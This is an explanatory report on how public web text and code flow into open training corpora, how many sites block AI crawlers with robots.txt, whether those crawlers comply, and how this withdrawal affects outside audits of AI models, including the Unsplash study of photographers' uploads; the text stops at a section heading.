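# The withdrawal of public code and writing, and its cost to external audits of AI

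## How public code and writing reach outside auditors

Large language models learn from corpora, which are very large collections of text and code that developers copy mostly from the public web. Researchers outside the AI companies also use corpora to check finished models. They look for test questions that a model may have seen in advance, the sources of its output, and harmful material in its training data. An external audit is an examination of this kind, of a model or its training, by people who do not work for the model's developer.

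These researchers depend heavily on open corpora, which anyone may download and search. Three of the best known, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, derive from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of billions of web pages. Since 2023, many website owners have told AI companies to keep their crawlers, the programs that automatically visit and copy pages, off their sites. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) warned that the closing of the open web would affect academic research as well as commercial AI. The effect on auditing depends on how public pages reach the auditors who search them.

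### From a web page to an open corpus

Suppose a chemistry teacher puts a page of worked exercises online. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, may find the page through a link on another site. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation lists candidate pages, sorts them by host and divides them among its servers. It usually takes a random selection of a site's pages and seldom copies a whole site, so the teacher's page may be missing from a release even if nobody objected to the copying.

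If CCBot does fetch the page, Common Crawl publishes it with the rest of that crawl. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Each release includes raw files, which hold the pages as CCBot received them, and a much smaller set of files with only the text. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists the compressed sizes for the August release as 84.78 tebibytes for the raw files and 5.84 tebibytes for the text files.

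Few people train a model on this material as it stands. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, and its partners turned it into Dolma 3, the corpus behind their Olmo 3 models. They started with 104 Common Crawl releases, stripped the formatting code from each page, and discarded spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and pages in languages other than English. Next they deleted exact copies. Where pages were near-copies, such as an article that two sites carry under different headers, they kept only the most recently crawled version. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across pages, keeping at least one instance of each.

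| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases, to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The team cut 9.7 billion documents to 3.15 billion by sorting them into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality and drawing more heavily on the better grades. The whole process kept about one document in eighty. Most of what it removed was junk, foreign-language text and duplicates, but any stage could have removed the teacher's exercises for reasons unrelated to consent.

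Public code and writing that survived selection are now in Dolma 3 Mix, a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). About three quarters of it comes from Common Crawl. The Olmo 3 team released this mix, the larger pool from which they drew it, and the software for each step. The models' weights and training code are also public, so Olmo 3 counts as fully open.

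Others can then build on the corpus. In *SwaFlow* (2026), a different group trained its own models on Dolma 3 Mix. The group found that some repeated passages in the published web data were marked for removal, but with no explanation of how to remove them, so it left them in. The marked passages appeared in 14.3% of documents but made up only 1.63% of the text. Leaving them in makes a small difference, which matters mainly to an auditor who wants to know exactly what a given model was trained on, and finding that out takes some care even with an open corpus.

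### From a repository to an open corpus

Code takes a different route, through archives. Suppose a programmer publishes a small library on GitHub in a repository, a project folder with its history of changes. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, periodically crawls hosting sites like GitHub and keeps what it finds. In January, Software Heritage (2026) reported holding more than 27 billion unique files from 421 million projects.

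BigCode, an open research collaboration stewarded by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, used this archive to build a code corpus, The Stack v2. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. BigCode started with the archive as it stood on 6 September 2023 and took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch. For almost 97% of repositories, it had no project-level licence information and had to scan individual files for licences. It kept files with permissive licences or no licence, and excluded those with commercial licences or copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes an adapted version to share it on the same terms.

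The team then filtered out machine-written files and searched for near-duplicates. They kept one file from each group of similar files, preferring files from repositories with more stars and more copies on GitHub. They also masked names, passwords and e-mail addresses, deleted known test solutions, and removed 59,442 files in which a scanner detected malware.

Programmers could opt out through BigCode's tool "Am I in The Stack", which let them look up their own repositories and ask for removal. By the November 2023 deadline, the team had removed 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations, a very small number beside a corpus of hundreds of millions of files. Opting out also gave programmers only partial control, because an open licence lets other people copy code into their own repositories. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) acknowledges that such copies are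 hard to eliminate when the original owner opts out.

BigCode published the archive's permanent identifiers for the files it used, so that others could trace them. The code in Dolma 3 came from Stack-Edu, a later selection from The Stack v2. As a result, Olmo 3, which came out in late 2025, was trained on web pages up to December 2024 but on code no newer than September 2023.

### What robots.txt can and cannot do

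The main point at which a website owner can step in is the crawl. Martijn Koster devised the usual method in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, define its current form. The owner places a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. Four lines are enough to shut out Common Crawl and admit everyone else:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

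The first line names CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and the second bars it from every address that begins with a slash, which is every address on the site. The asterisk in the third line stands for any crawler the file does not name, and the fourth line gives those crawlers access to everything. Common Crawl recommends the first two lines to site owners who want to keep CCBot out, and promises to obey them.

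Compliance with these rules is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" them and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to block access needs a password or another security measure.

A second weakness, more important for auditing, is that the file names crawlers but has no standard way to name uses. The chemistry teacher might welcome researchers and object to commercial training, but CCBot collects pages for both. Blocking CCBot keeps the page out of future releases that auditors would search. Blocking only OpenAI's crawler leaves the page open to CCBot, and so to any company that downloads Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues point out that a site's terms of service can distinguish between uses, but that most automatic crawlers ignore them.

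The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group on this problem. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, propose an extra line for robots.txt, "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", that would let an owner admit a crawler but refuse AI training. In principle, the teacher's page could then stay in an archive for auditors. But the group is still some way from agreement. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*, warn that their draft list of permitted terms does not reflect a consensus, and the group's chairs have cut back the disputed terms to finish a basic version. The group plans no means of enforcement, so following the new line would be voluntary, as it is for the existing ones.

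Finally, robots.txt applies only to future visits. If the teacher blocks CCBot today, earlier copies of the page stay in past releases and in every corpus researchers have made from them, unless their holders agree to delete them.

### Stock and flow

The stock of public work is what somebody has already collected, and the flow is the new public work that a crawler can still collect. A block in robots.txt reduces only the flow, while deleting an archive or dataset reduces the stock.

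The August 2026 Common Crawl release contains 2.14 billion pages. Paris and colleagues count 0.7 billion of them at addresses that CCBot had never visited before. The other two thirds are return visits. Some of the revisited pages will have changed since the last visit, so the count of new addresses understates the amount of new text.

C4's text comes from a single crawl in April 2019, and websites' later refusals to be crawled have not removed any of it. It remains as useful as ever for auditing a model trained on it, but it can't help with questions about events, software or test papers from 2026. The damage from blocking therefore grows slowly, as open corpora fall further behind the web that developers can still reach.

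The size of Common Crawl's releases is a poor measure of this damage because it depends on how much Common Crawl sets out to fetch as well as how many sites refuse. Evidence of withdrawal therefore has to come from the sites themselves. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reported 2.61 billion pages, and the October 2026 release was about 17% smaller. But the monthly totals in between rose and fell, from 2.3 billion in January to 1.97 billion in March and 2.19 billion in April. Counts of new addresses, which track the flow of new material more closely, changed much less, from 747 million in October 2025 to roughly 700 million in August 2026.

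### What auditors do with a corpus

One use is to check for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data. A model that has already seen a test may score well from memory, which exaggerates its ability. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found material from several such tests in C4. *What Carries Forward* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites their audit as one of the reasons pretraining data need outside scrutiny.

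Auditors also try to trace what a model writes to the texts it learned from, a task called data attribution. They may look for word-for-word matches or estimate how much a text influenced the output. Ettinger and colleagues present data attribution as a main benefit of full openness, since anyone can trace Olmo 3's written reasoning back to its training data.

Third, auditors search the data for harmful content, such as private information, malicious code or abusive text. Leaving text out can also cause harm. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities, which nobody could have learned from the finished models alone.

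### When the open corpus is only a stand-in

All of this is most reliable when the corpus is the one the model trained on. That is the case for Olmo 3, but the developers of most prominent models keep their training data private, including the developers of many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. As a result, according to Lozhkov and colleagues, creators cannot tell whether a developer used their work, social scientists cannot examine the data for bias, and other developers cannot judge how far tests have leaked into the training data.

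An auditor of a closed model can still search an open corpus such as Dolma 3 to infer what the model was trained on. The inference can be wrong, because the model's developer may have filtered out a passage that is in Dolma 3, or may have used its own crawler or a paid licence to get a passage that Dolma 3 lacks.

Knowing the names of a developer's sources does not help much. As Ul Islam and Zaman observe, a developer that says it used "Common Crawl" has not said which pages it selected or what it did to them. Dolma 3 illustrates how wide the choice is. Ettinger and colleagues had 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned web text and used 4.51 trillion in the final mix. They had 137 billion tokens of code and used it about three times over, for a total of 409 billion. Someone who knew only that Olmo 3 was trained on Common Crawl and GitHub could not have guessed how much of either was used.

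Withdrawal can make an open corpus a worse substitute for a commercial developer's closed one, depending on who respects the withdrawal. CCBot obeys robots.txt, as does the crawler the Olmo team used to gather scientific papers, which also does not bypass paywalls. If commercial developers obey robots.txt too, a withdrawn page disappears from both the open and closed corpora, and the open corpus remains about as good a guide to the closed one as before. If they ignore robots.txt, or buy access that a non-profit cannot afford, they keep the page and auditors lose it. Finding nothing in a search of the open corpus then becomes increasingly weak evidence about the developer's model.

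### The chain from refusal to a weaker audit

The claim that withdrawal harms external auditing has four links, and any one of them could break.

1. Creators withdraw. They block crawlers, take work down or publish less. A block aimed at one company's crawler may leave CCBot free to continue, in which case the open archive loses nothing.
2. Open corpora shrink or age. This need not follow if the blocked pages are few, if other sites carry copies, or if filters would have discarded the pages anyway.
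3. Audits weaken. For that to happen, the missing material has to be material that some check needs. It also has to be the absence of this material that stops the auditor. Where a developer hides its training data, a complete copy of the public web would still leave the auditor guessing.
4. No substitute fills the gap. Developers could disclose more, or let auditors inspect the real data under supervision. Corpus builders could ask creators for permission, and the law or the creators themselves could exempt research from a refusal. If any of these worked well enough, auditors could lose part of the open web and still do their job.

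## How many websites refuse AI crawlers

Published estimates of the share of websites that refuse AI crawlers range from under 1% to about 80%, mainly because researchers counted different kinds of sites. Small websites rarely refuse, popular ones refuse more often, and established news publishers refuse most often. Refusals of CCBot matter most to outside auditors because they keep pages out of the archive used to build C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

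### The 2024 baseline

Longpre and colleagues made the first large measurement of refusals over time. They chose about 14,000 domains that had supplied text to those three corpora. About 3,950 were the corpora's largest sources of text, and they drew another 10,000 at random from the domains that all three corpora share. They used the Internet Archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

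A domain's text counted as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one AI company or web archive from the whole site. Restricted text made up about 1% of the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus. News sites accounted for much of the increase. By 2024, nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sources was restricted, up from 3% a year earlier.

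These figures overstate how much text open corpora stood to lose, because sites that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted even though Common Crawl could still copy them. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text refused OpenAI, while sites with 13.3% refused Common Crawl.

The same team found that 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or use for AI. This estimate is rough, and a second calculation in the paper gives 43%, plus or minus 15 percentage points. Since most crawlers ignore such terms, the figure matters mainly to corpus builders and developers who worry about being sued.

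Longpre and colleagues expected another 2% to 4% of the text in the three corpora to become closed to AI crawlers by April 2025. Blocking by popular sites was already growing more slowly by then. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. Blocks on AI crawlers surged in late 2023, soon after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, and then rose slowly. By October 2024, 12% to 14% of the largest sites fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the others, and the rate among the largest had begun to decline.

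### Ordinary sites, popular sites and news sites

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million websites that Chrome users visit most. In the late summer of 2025, 10.6% of them barred GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data, and 9.5% barred CCBot. Some of these owners want hardly any crawlers, since 4.0% of the sites barred even Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot. The share barring GPTBot also varied by subject, from 4% of shopping sites to over 14% of news and entertainment sites.

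A sample of a million sites covers only the more popular part of the web, but *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) includes far less popular sites. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl's recent releases. Of the 3,445,751 domains that responded, only 45,837 (1.3%) carried an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

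These rates are low even though Lawenda counted metadata tags and plain-language statements as well as robots.txt rules that name an AI crawler. He left out rules that bar every crawler because they don't show an objection to AI in particular, but including them would raise the range only to between 1.19% and 4.03%. Here too, popular sites opted out much more often, with those on a worldwide popularity list doing so 3.6 to 13 times as often as unlisted ones, depending on the country.

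Lawenda also read a sample of terms of service and estimated that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries use them to opt out of data mining or AI training. This is compatible with the 45% for C4, because Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling, which are much older and more common than clauses about AI, and measured the share of text instead of the share of sites. They found restrictive terms on 51.2% of the 2,000 largest sources, compared with 15.7% of randomly chosen ones.

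Some website owners have a commercial reason to admit crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies, whose websites exist to attract customers. Of these companies, 3.2% blocked a crawler that collects training data and 0.5% blocked one that serves AI search. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data.

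News publishers are among the sites most likely to refuse AI crawlers. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, as cited by Lawenda, found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI by the end of 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) examined news sites that an independent rating organisation considers highly factual and credible. Of the 3,179 with a robots.txt file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, according to archived copies. Refusal spread quickly in this group even as its spread slowed among popular sites in general.

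Rates differ in other samples of publishers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count by a news industry standards body, covers 504 publishers. Of these, 41.3% refuse CCBot, and about half refuse none of the 63 AI crawlers on IPTC's list. In FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, a consultancy's review of 70 large publishers, 57 fully block at least one AI crawler. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 34% of the 50 biggest, including the BBC and *The New York Times*, block every AI crawler in the analysis, while 14%, including Fox News and Politico, allow them all.

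A few publishers now refuse all crawlers by default instead of listing the ones they don't want. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones changed the robots.txt files of its consumer news sites in this way in May 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* allows just over 60 crawlers, including those of search engines and three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the paper's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse by default. A new research crawler is allowed under an ordinary robots.txt file until the site's owner objects, but under a default refusal its operator has to ask first. A university group that wants to build a corpus from thousands of sites can't negotiate with each of them.

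### Counting sites and counting text

The rates differ partly because some measure the share of websites and others the share of text. In a hypothetical web of 1,000 sites, 20 large sites hold 40% of the text, and five of them block a crawler. The other 980 hold the remaining 60%, and 29 of them block it. If text is spread evenly within each group, the blocks cover 3.4% of sites and about 12% of the text.

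| | Large sites | Small sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Sites that block | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| Share of sites that block | 25% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Share of all text | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of all text behind a block | 10% | 1.8% | 11.8% |

The five large sites that refuse crawlers hold a quarter of the large sites' text, or 10% of the total. The 29 small sites that refuse hold 29/980 of the other 60%, or about 1.8%. So a researcher who samples sites at random will correctly report 3.4%, one who looks only at large sites will correctly report 25%, and one who measures by share of text will correctly report 11.8%. Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern on the real web, where 3.4% of randomly chosen domains and 26.5% of the 2,000 largest had restrictive robots.txt files.

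Auditors search text, so the share of text is usually more useful to them than the share of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this share for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus that Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl for educational value. They sampled its pages from popular domains and checked the current rules for each exact address. Over 20% of the sampled text that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from addresses that barred its crawler by August 2025.

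That loss is much larger than one would expect from the 9.5% of popular sites that block CCBot. It affects new and revised pages, not the copies already in FineWeb-Edu. The figure would probably be lower for the whole corpus, because the sample covered only popular domains, which refuse crawlers more often than obscure ones.

### Who sets the signal

Many website owners have never written a robots.txt file. The company that hosts their site or supplies its software writes one for them, so one decision by that company can change the file on thousands of sites at once.

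Lawenda traced opt-outs to their authors by comparing each robots.txt file with the standard files of hosting companies and other suppliers. Defaults set by these companies produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Most Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Between August and September 2026, a line allowing search but not AI training was added to Shoptet's files. About 60% of its Czech and Slovak shops have this line. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

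Website owners rarely block AI crawlers when they have to do it themselves. Squarespace, which hosts websites for individuals and small businesses, offers a switch that blocks AI crawlers, and 0.19% of its sites in the five countries use it. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant objects, and 95.2% of its shops block them.

Website owners may object to AI crawlers even if they haven't used a switch to block them. Liu and colleagues studied the personal websites of 1,182 American artists and found that 17% of those on Squarespace blocked AI crawlers. Their sample is older than Lawenda's and from another country, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people with a strong motive find the switch. Many artists don't have one. Of the eight most common hosting services, only the paid version of Wix let them edit robots.txt directly. Carbonmade blocked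 GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers, and most of the others blocked AI crawlers for none. The same team surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

The rates are therefore a poor measure of what creators want. A default setting can count a shopkeeper with no opinion as refusing, while an artist who objects strongly may appear to consent. Mistakes also distort the rates. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but did not block its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

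Most of the opt-outs on Lawenda's lists do not stop Common Crawl from copying pages, although the builder of an open corpus might later choose to respect them and discard the pages. Shoptet's default line, for example, is a request to companies not to train on its shops' pages. It does not block any crawler, so Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, can keep copying them. Signals of this type make up 81% of Czech and 75% of Slovak opt-outs on the lists. Among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, the share that also block CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

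### The sites that Common Crawl cannot count

Lawenda's lists tend to omit sites that refuse crawlers, a flaw he measured himself. The lists come mostly from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, so a site that has long blocked its crawler, CCBot, seldom appears in a release or in a list made from one.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes every registered name, so Lawenda could measure the error there. He drew 10,000 Slovak domains at random, of which 7,787 answered. The opt-out rate was 4.30%. On the Slovak list from Common Crawl it was 2.94%, about a third lower.

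Blocks on CCBot account for nearly all of the difference. They appeared on 2.75% of the sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it, while other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups. Combining the two groups gives an estimate that roughly 2.1% of Slovak sites block CCBot, six times the rate among sites in the archive. Auditors who rely on Common Crawl's own releases would therefore underestimate the losses that most concern them.

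The size of the error in other countries is unknown, because their registries do not publish complete lists. The error should hardly affect the 2024 baseline, because Longpre and colleagues took their domains from corpora that Common Crawl had supplied by June 2023, before most sites began to block AI crawlers. But their sample includes no sites that have opened since then.

### When a refused request counts as a refusal

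Researchers can overestimate how many websites refuse AI crawlers by including those that reject a request for the robots.txt file itself, usually with error code 401 or 403. Under the robots.txt standard, such an error means the file is unavailable, and a crawler may proceed as if the site had no rules.

AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), a November census of the 10,000 most popular websites, at first counted sites that rejected its request for robots.txt as blocking every crawler. It retrieved 6,368 files, of which about 1,070 blocked GPTBot. Adding the 715 sites that rejected the request gave roughly 1,785 out of 7,083 sites, or 25.2%. Four days later AnswerIndex removed the 715 sites and published a corrected rate of 16.8%.

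| Crawler | Purpose | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Public archive | 26.1% | 17.8% |
| GPTBot | Training data for OpenAI | 25.2% | 16.8% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI's search results | 16.2% | 6.7% |

The mistake added the same 715 sites to every crawler's total, so it distorted the smallest rate most, proportionally. It more than doubled the figure for OAI-SearchBot and hid much of the difference in refusal rates between training and search crawlers.

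The corrected rates may err in the other direction, because a site that rejects a request for robots.txt often has a firewall that may also reject CCBot. Robots.txt files do not show how common this is. Deck reports that People Inc., an American magazine publisher, went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000 when it began using technical means to block unknown bots at the start of 2026. Such blocks do not rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt, and counts of robots.txt files leave them out.

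### Common Crawl shut out, OpenAI let in

Auditors are at the greatest disadvantage when a site refuses Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, but admits OpenAI. Sites now refuse the two at similar rates, though in the most recent counts they refuse Common Crawl slightly more often.

| What the researchers counted | Date | Refuse OpenAI | Refuse Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from C4's largest sources (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 25.9% | 13.3% |
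| One million popular sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Late summer 2025 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 504 publishers (IPTC) | 2026 | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| 569 start-up sites (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 most popular sites, corrected (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | 16.8% | 17.8% |

The samples are too different for the table to show a trend. Search Engine Journal reports a wider gap among the most visited American and British news sites, where 75% refused CCBot and 62% refused GPTBot. Site owners have a reason to block CCBot, since any AI company can download the archive it collects.

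Licensing deals can widen the gap. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that lifted their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many owned by publishers that have public agreements with OpenAI. Future, a publisher of technology and hobby magazines, dropped the block on more than ten of its sites and left the rest of each robots.txt file unchanged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Times*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring those of other AI companies. Such deals are still few, but they involve big publishers with a lot of carefully edited text, which auditors would find hardest to replace.

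### Which crawlers obey

A website's refusal affects a developer's corpus only if the developer's crawler complies with it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers comply, using a busy website at Duke University. They posted four robots.txt files in turn, each for two weeks, and recorded what crawlers did. The strictest file barred most crawlers from everything except robots.txt itself, so a compliant crawler would request only that file.

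GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot obeyed the full ban completely. So did ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and the crawler for Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for research papers. Only 20% of the requests from Perplexity's crawler complied, 4% of those from Apple's, and 3% of those from Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Under a milder file that left one part of the site open, about 70% of GPTBot's requests went to pages outside that part, while ClaudeBot and Amazonbot still complied.

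Some of the violations may come from impostors, because any program can call itself Applebot. In tests on their own websites, Liu and colleagues found that Apple's crawler and six others, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, obeyed. Bytespider was the only large crawler collecting training data that did not. Sites that block CCBot are also scarce in Lawenda's Common Crawl lists, which is further evidence, on a far larger scale, that CCBot obeys.

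TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools to monitor and charge bots, reports worse compliance. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit profits when publishers distrust robots.txt, but its numbers can be accurate without contradicting the controlled tests, because they cover AI bots of every type, including many that fetch a page to answer a user's question. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) describes a TollBit measurement for the first half of 2026 that covers only these fetchers, not training crawlers.

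The best evidence indicates that the main American developers' declared training crawlers obey a full ban. Where a site bans both these crawlers and CCBot, an open corpus should therefore remain about as good a stand-in for a closed one as before. But the tests rely on the names crawlers declare, so they cannot detect a company that crawls under a false name or buys the same text from someone else.

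### Less reliable sources stay open

Refusal also changes the mix of sources still open to AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared their reputable news sites with misinformation sites, which the same organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates as unreliable and low in credibility. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

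Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same pattern in 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Their result is only partly independent, since they used ratings from the same organisation. They also found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

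Robots.txt files may exaggerate how much more open misinformation sites are to AI crawlers than reputable sites. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked both, a much smaller gap than in their robots.txt files.

Open corpora show signs of the skew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared an early release of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, with one from 2025. The share of text from highly factual news outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the shares from strongly partisan outlets on the left and right had grown. Blocking is a plausible cause, but the early release dates from 2020, three years before the blocks began, so other changes in what Common Crawl collects could also have contributed. The researchers found no general decline in quality. The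 proportion of FineWeb that a language model graded as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

The effect on an audit depends on what the auditor is looking for. Someone checking for leaked school exercises may notice little change. But an auditor tracing where a model learned a claim about recent politics is more likely to find a partisan site that repeated the claim than the newspaper that first reported it, even if the developer had licensed the newspaper and trained on the original article.

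## Whether writers, artists and programmers publish less

A website that blocks AI crawlers usually stays open to human readers. Creators who object more strongly can stop publishing, which keeps their new work from readers, archives and AI companies. The best evidence that some do so comes from a photography website, whose contributors posted fewer pictures after it released their work for AI training. Public coding activity is growing quickly, though AI agents now produce an unknown share of it.

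### The Unsplash experiment

Unsplash hosts about 6 million pictures that anyone may use for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released two datasets for AI research. Anyone could download the smaller one, which covered 25,000 nature pictures, and use it to train commercial AI. The larger one covered the whole site, but Unsplash gave it only to non-commercial researchers who applied. Both contained descriptions of the pictures, such as keywords and colours, and the pictures were easy to download separately. Photographers received no payment and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

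Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, treated the release as a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort people into groups almost at random. Unsplash had chosen the pictures with a database query for those that the site's editors had featured and that image-recognition software had labelled "nature" with over 90% confidence. The query stopped at 25,000 results and set no order, so chance largely determined which eligible pictures were included. The researchers compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the smaller dataset with 3,754 who had eligible pictures but none in it.

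They used a method called difference in differences, which in its simplest form is:

```
effect = (included after - included before)
       - (excluded after - excluded before)
```

Each term is a group's average number of uploads per month. Subtracting the second line removes the effect of anything that changed uploads equally in both groups, such as a general loss of interest in the site.

The two groups' uploads had moved in parallel for 18 months before the release. Afterwards, the included photographers' uploads fell by 1.11 pictures a month relative to the excluded group's, equal to 38% of their earlier average of 2.90. The gap appeared immediately and lasted until the data ended in 2023.

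Few photographers left Unsplash altogether. In May 2023, 96.2% of those excluded from the dataset still had pictures on the site, and the rate for those included was less than one percentage point lower. Pictures in the dataset were slightly more likely to remain online than pictures outside it. The release therefore reduced uploads of new pictures but had little effect on those already online.

Professionals reacted most strongly. Among the included photographers, those with professional equipment cut their uploads by 1.18 pictures a month, while the others cut theirs by 0.67. Those who advertised themselves for hire cut theirs by 1.61, compared with 0.72 for those who didn't. The overall effect grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out, an image generator that anyone with a good home computer could run.

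These patterns suggest that photographers feared competition from AI, but the evidence is indirect. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* points out that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. Peukert and colleagues did read comments on photography forums, where professionals complained that Unsplash was devaluing their work and some hobbyists were happy with the exposure. Included photographers were also three times as likely as excluded ones to join Unsplash+, a later service that pays contributors and forbids AI training on their pictures.

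The researchers also followed 1,084 photographers who listed an Instagram account on their Unsplash profile. Of these, the included photographers posted about half a picture a month less on Unsplash, relative to the excluded ones. On Instagram the difference was almost exactly zero, so they had neither moved their work there nor stopped posting pictures online. This comparison is rough, because the researchers could see only the 20 most recent posts on each Instagram account.

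### How large the effect was

The figure of 38% is probably too high. The included photographers had been posting more than twice as often as the excluded ones, since prolific photographers had more chances of getting a picture into the dataset. A decline unrelated to AI can therefore look like an effect of the release. Suppose one group posts 3 pictures a month and the other 1.3, and both start posting half as much. The first group drops by 1.5 pictures and the second by 0.65. The difference of 0.85 pictures looks like a 28% effect, even though both groups declined by the same proportion.

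One way around the problem is to compare percentage changes, which Peukert and colleagues did as a check using Poisson regression. They found no significant effect across all the photographers, but a significant drop of about 16% after excluding the most prolific 5%, and about 18% after excluding the top 10%. They prefer their main method, partly because a few very prolific photographers can sway the Poisson result.

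Another way to make the groups more comparable is to look only at photographers with a single picture in the dataset. They made up about 60% of the included group and had been posting 1.4 pictures a month, close to the excluded group's average, so a shared decline would have affected both groups about equally. Their uploads fell by 22%. Uploads fell by 45% among photographers with several pictures in the dataset, but they had been posting 5.1 pictures a month, which makes them much harder to compare with the excluded group. The evidence for an effect of about a fifth is therefore stronger than the evidence for one of two fifths.

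The Instagram results don't settle the question, because the two groups had posted there at nearly the same rate and a decline in both would not have shown up in the comparison. The same doubt applies to the researchers' estimate that releasing the whole site for commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%. It also assumes every contributor would react like the photographers whose work the editors had featured.

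### From photographs to text and code

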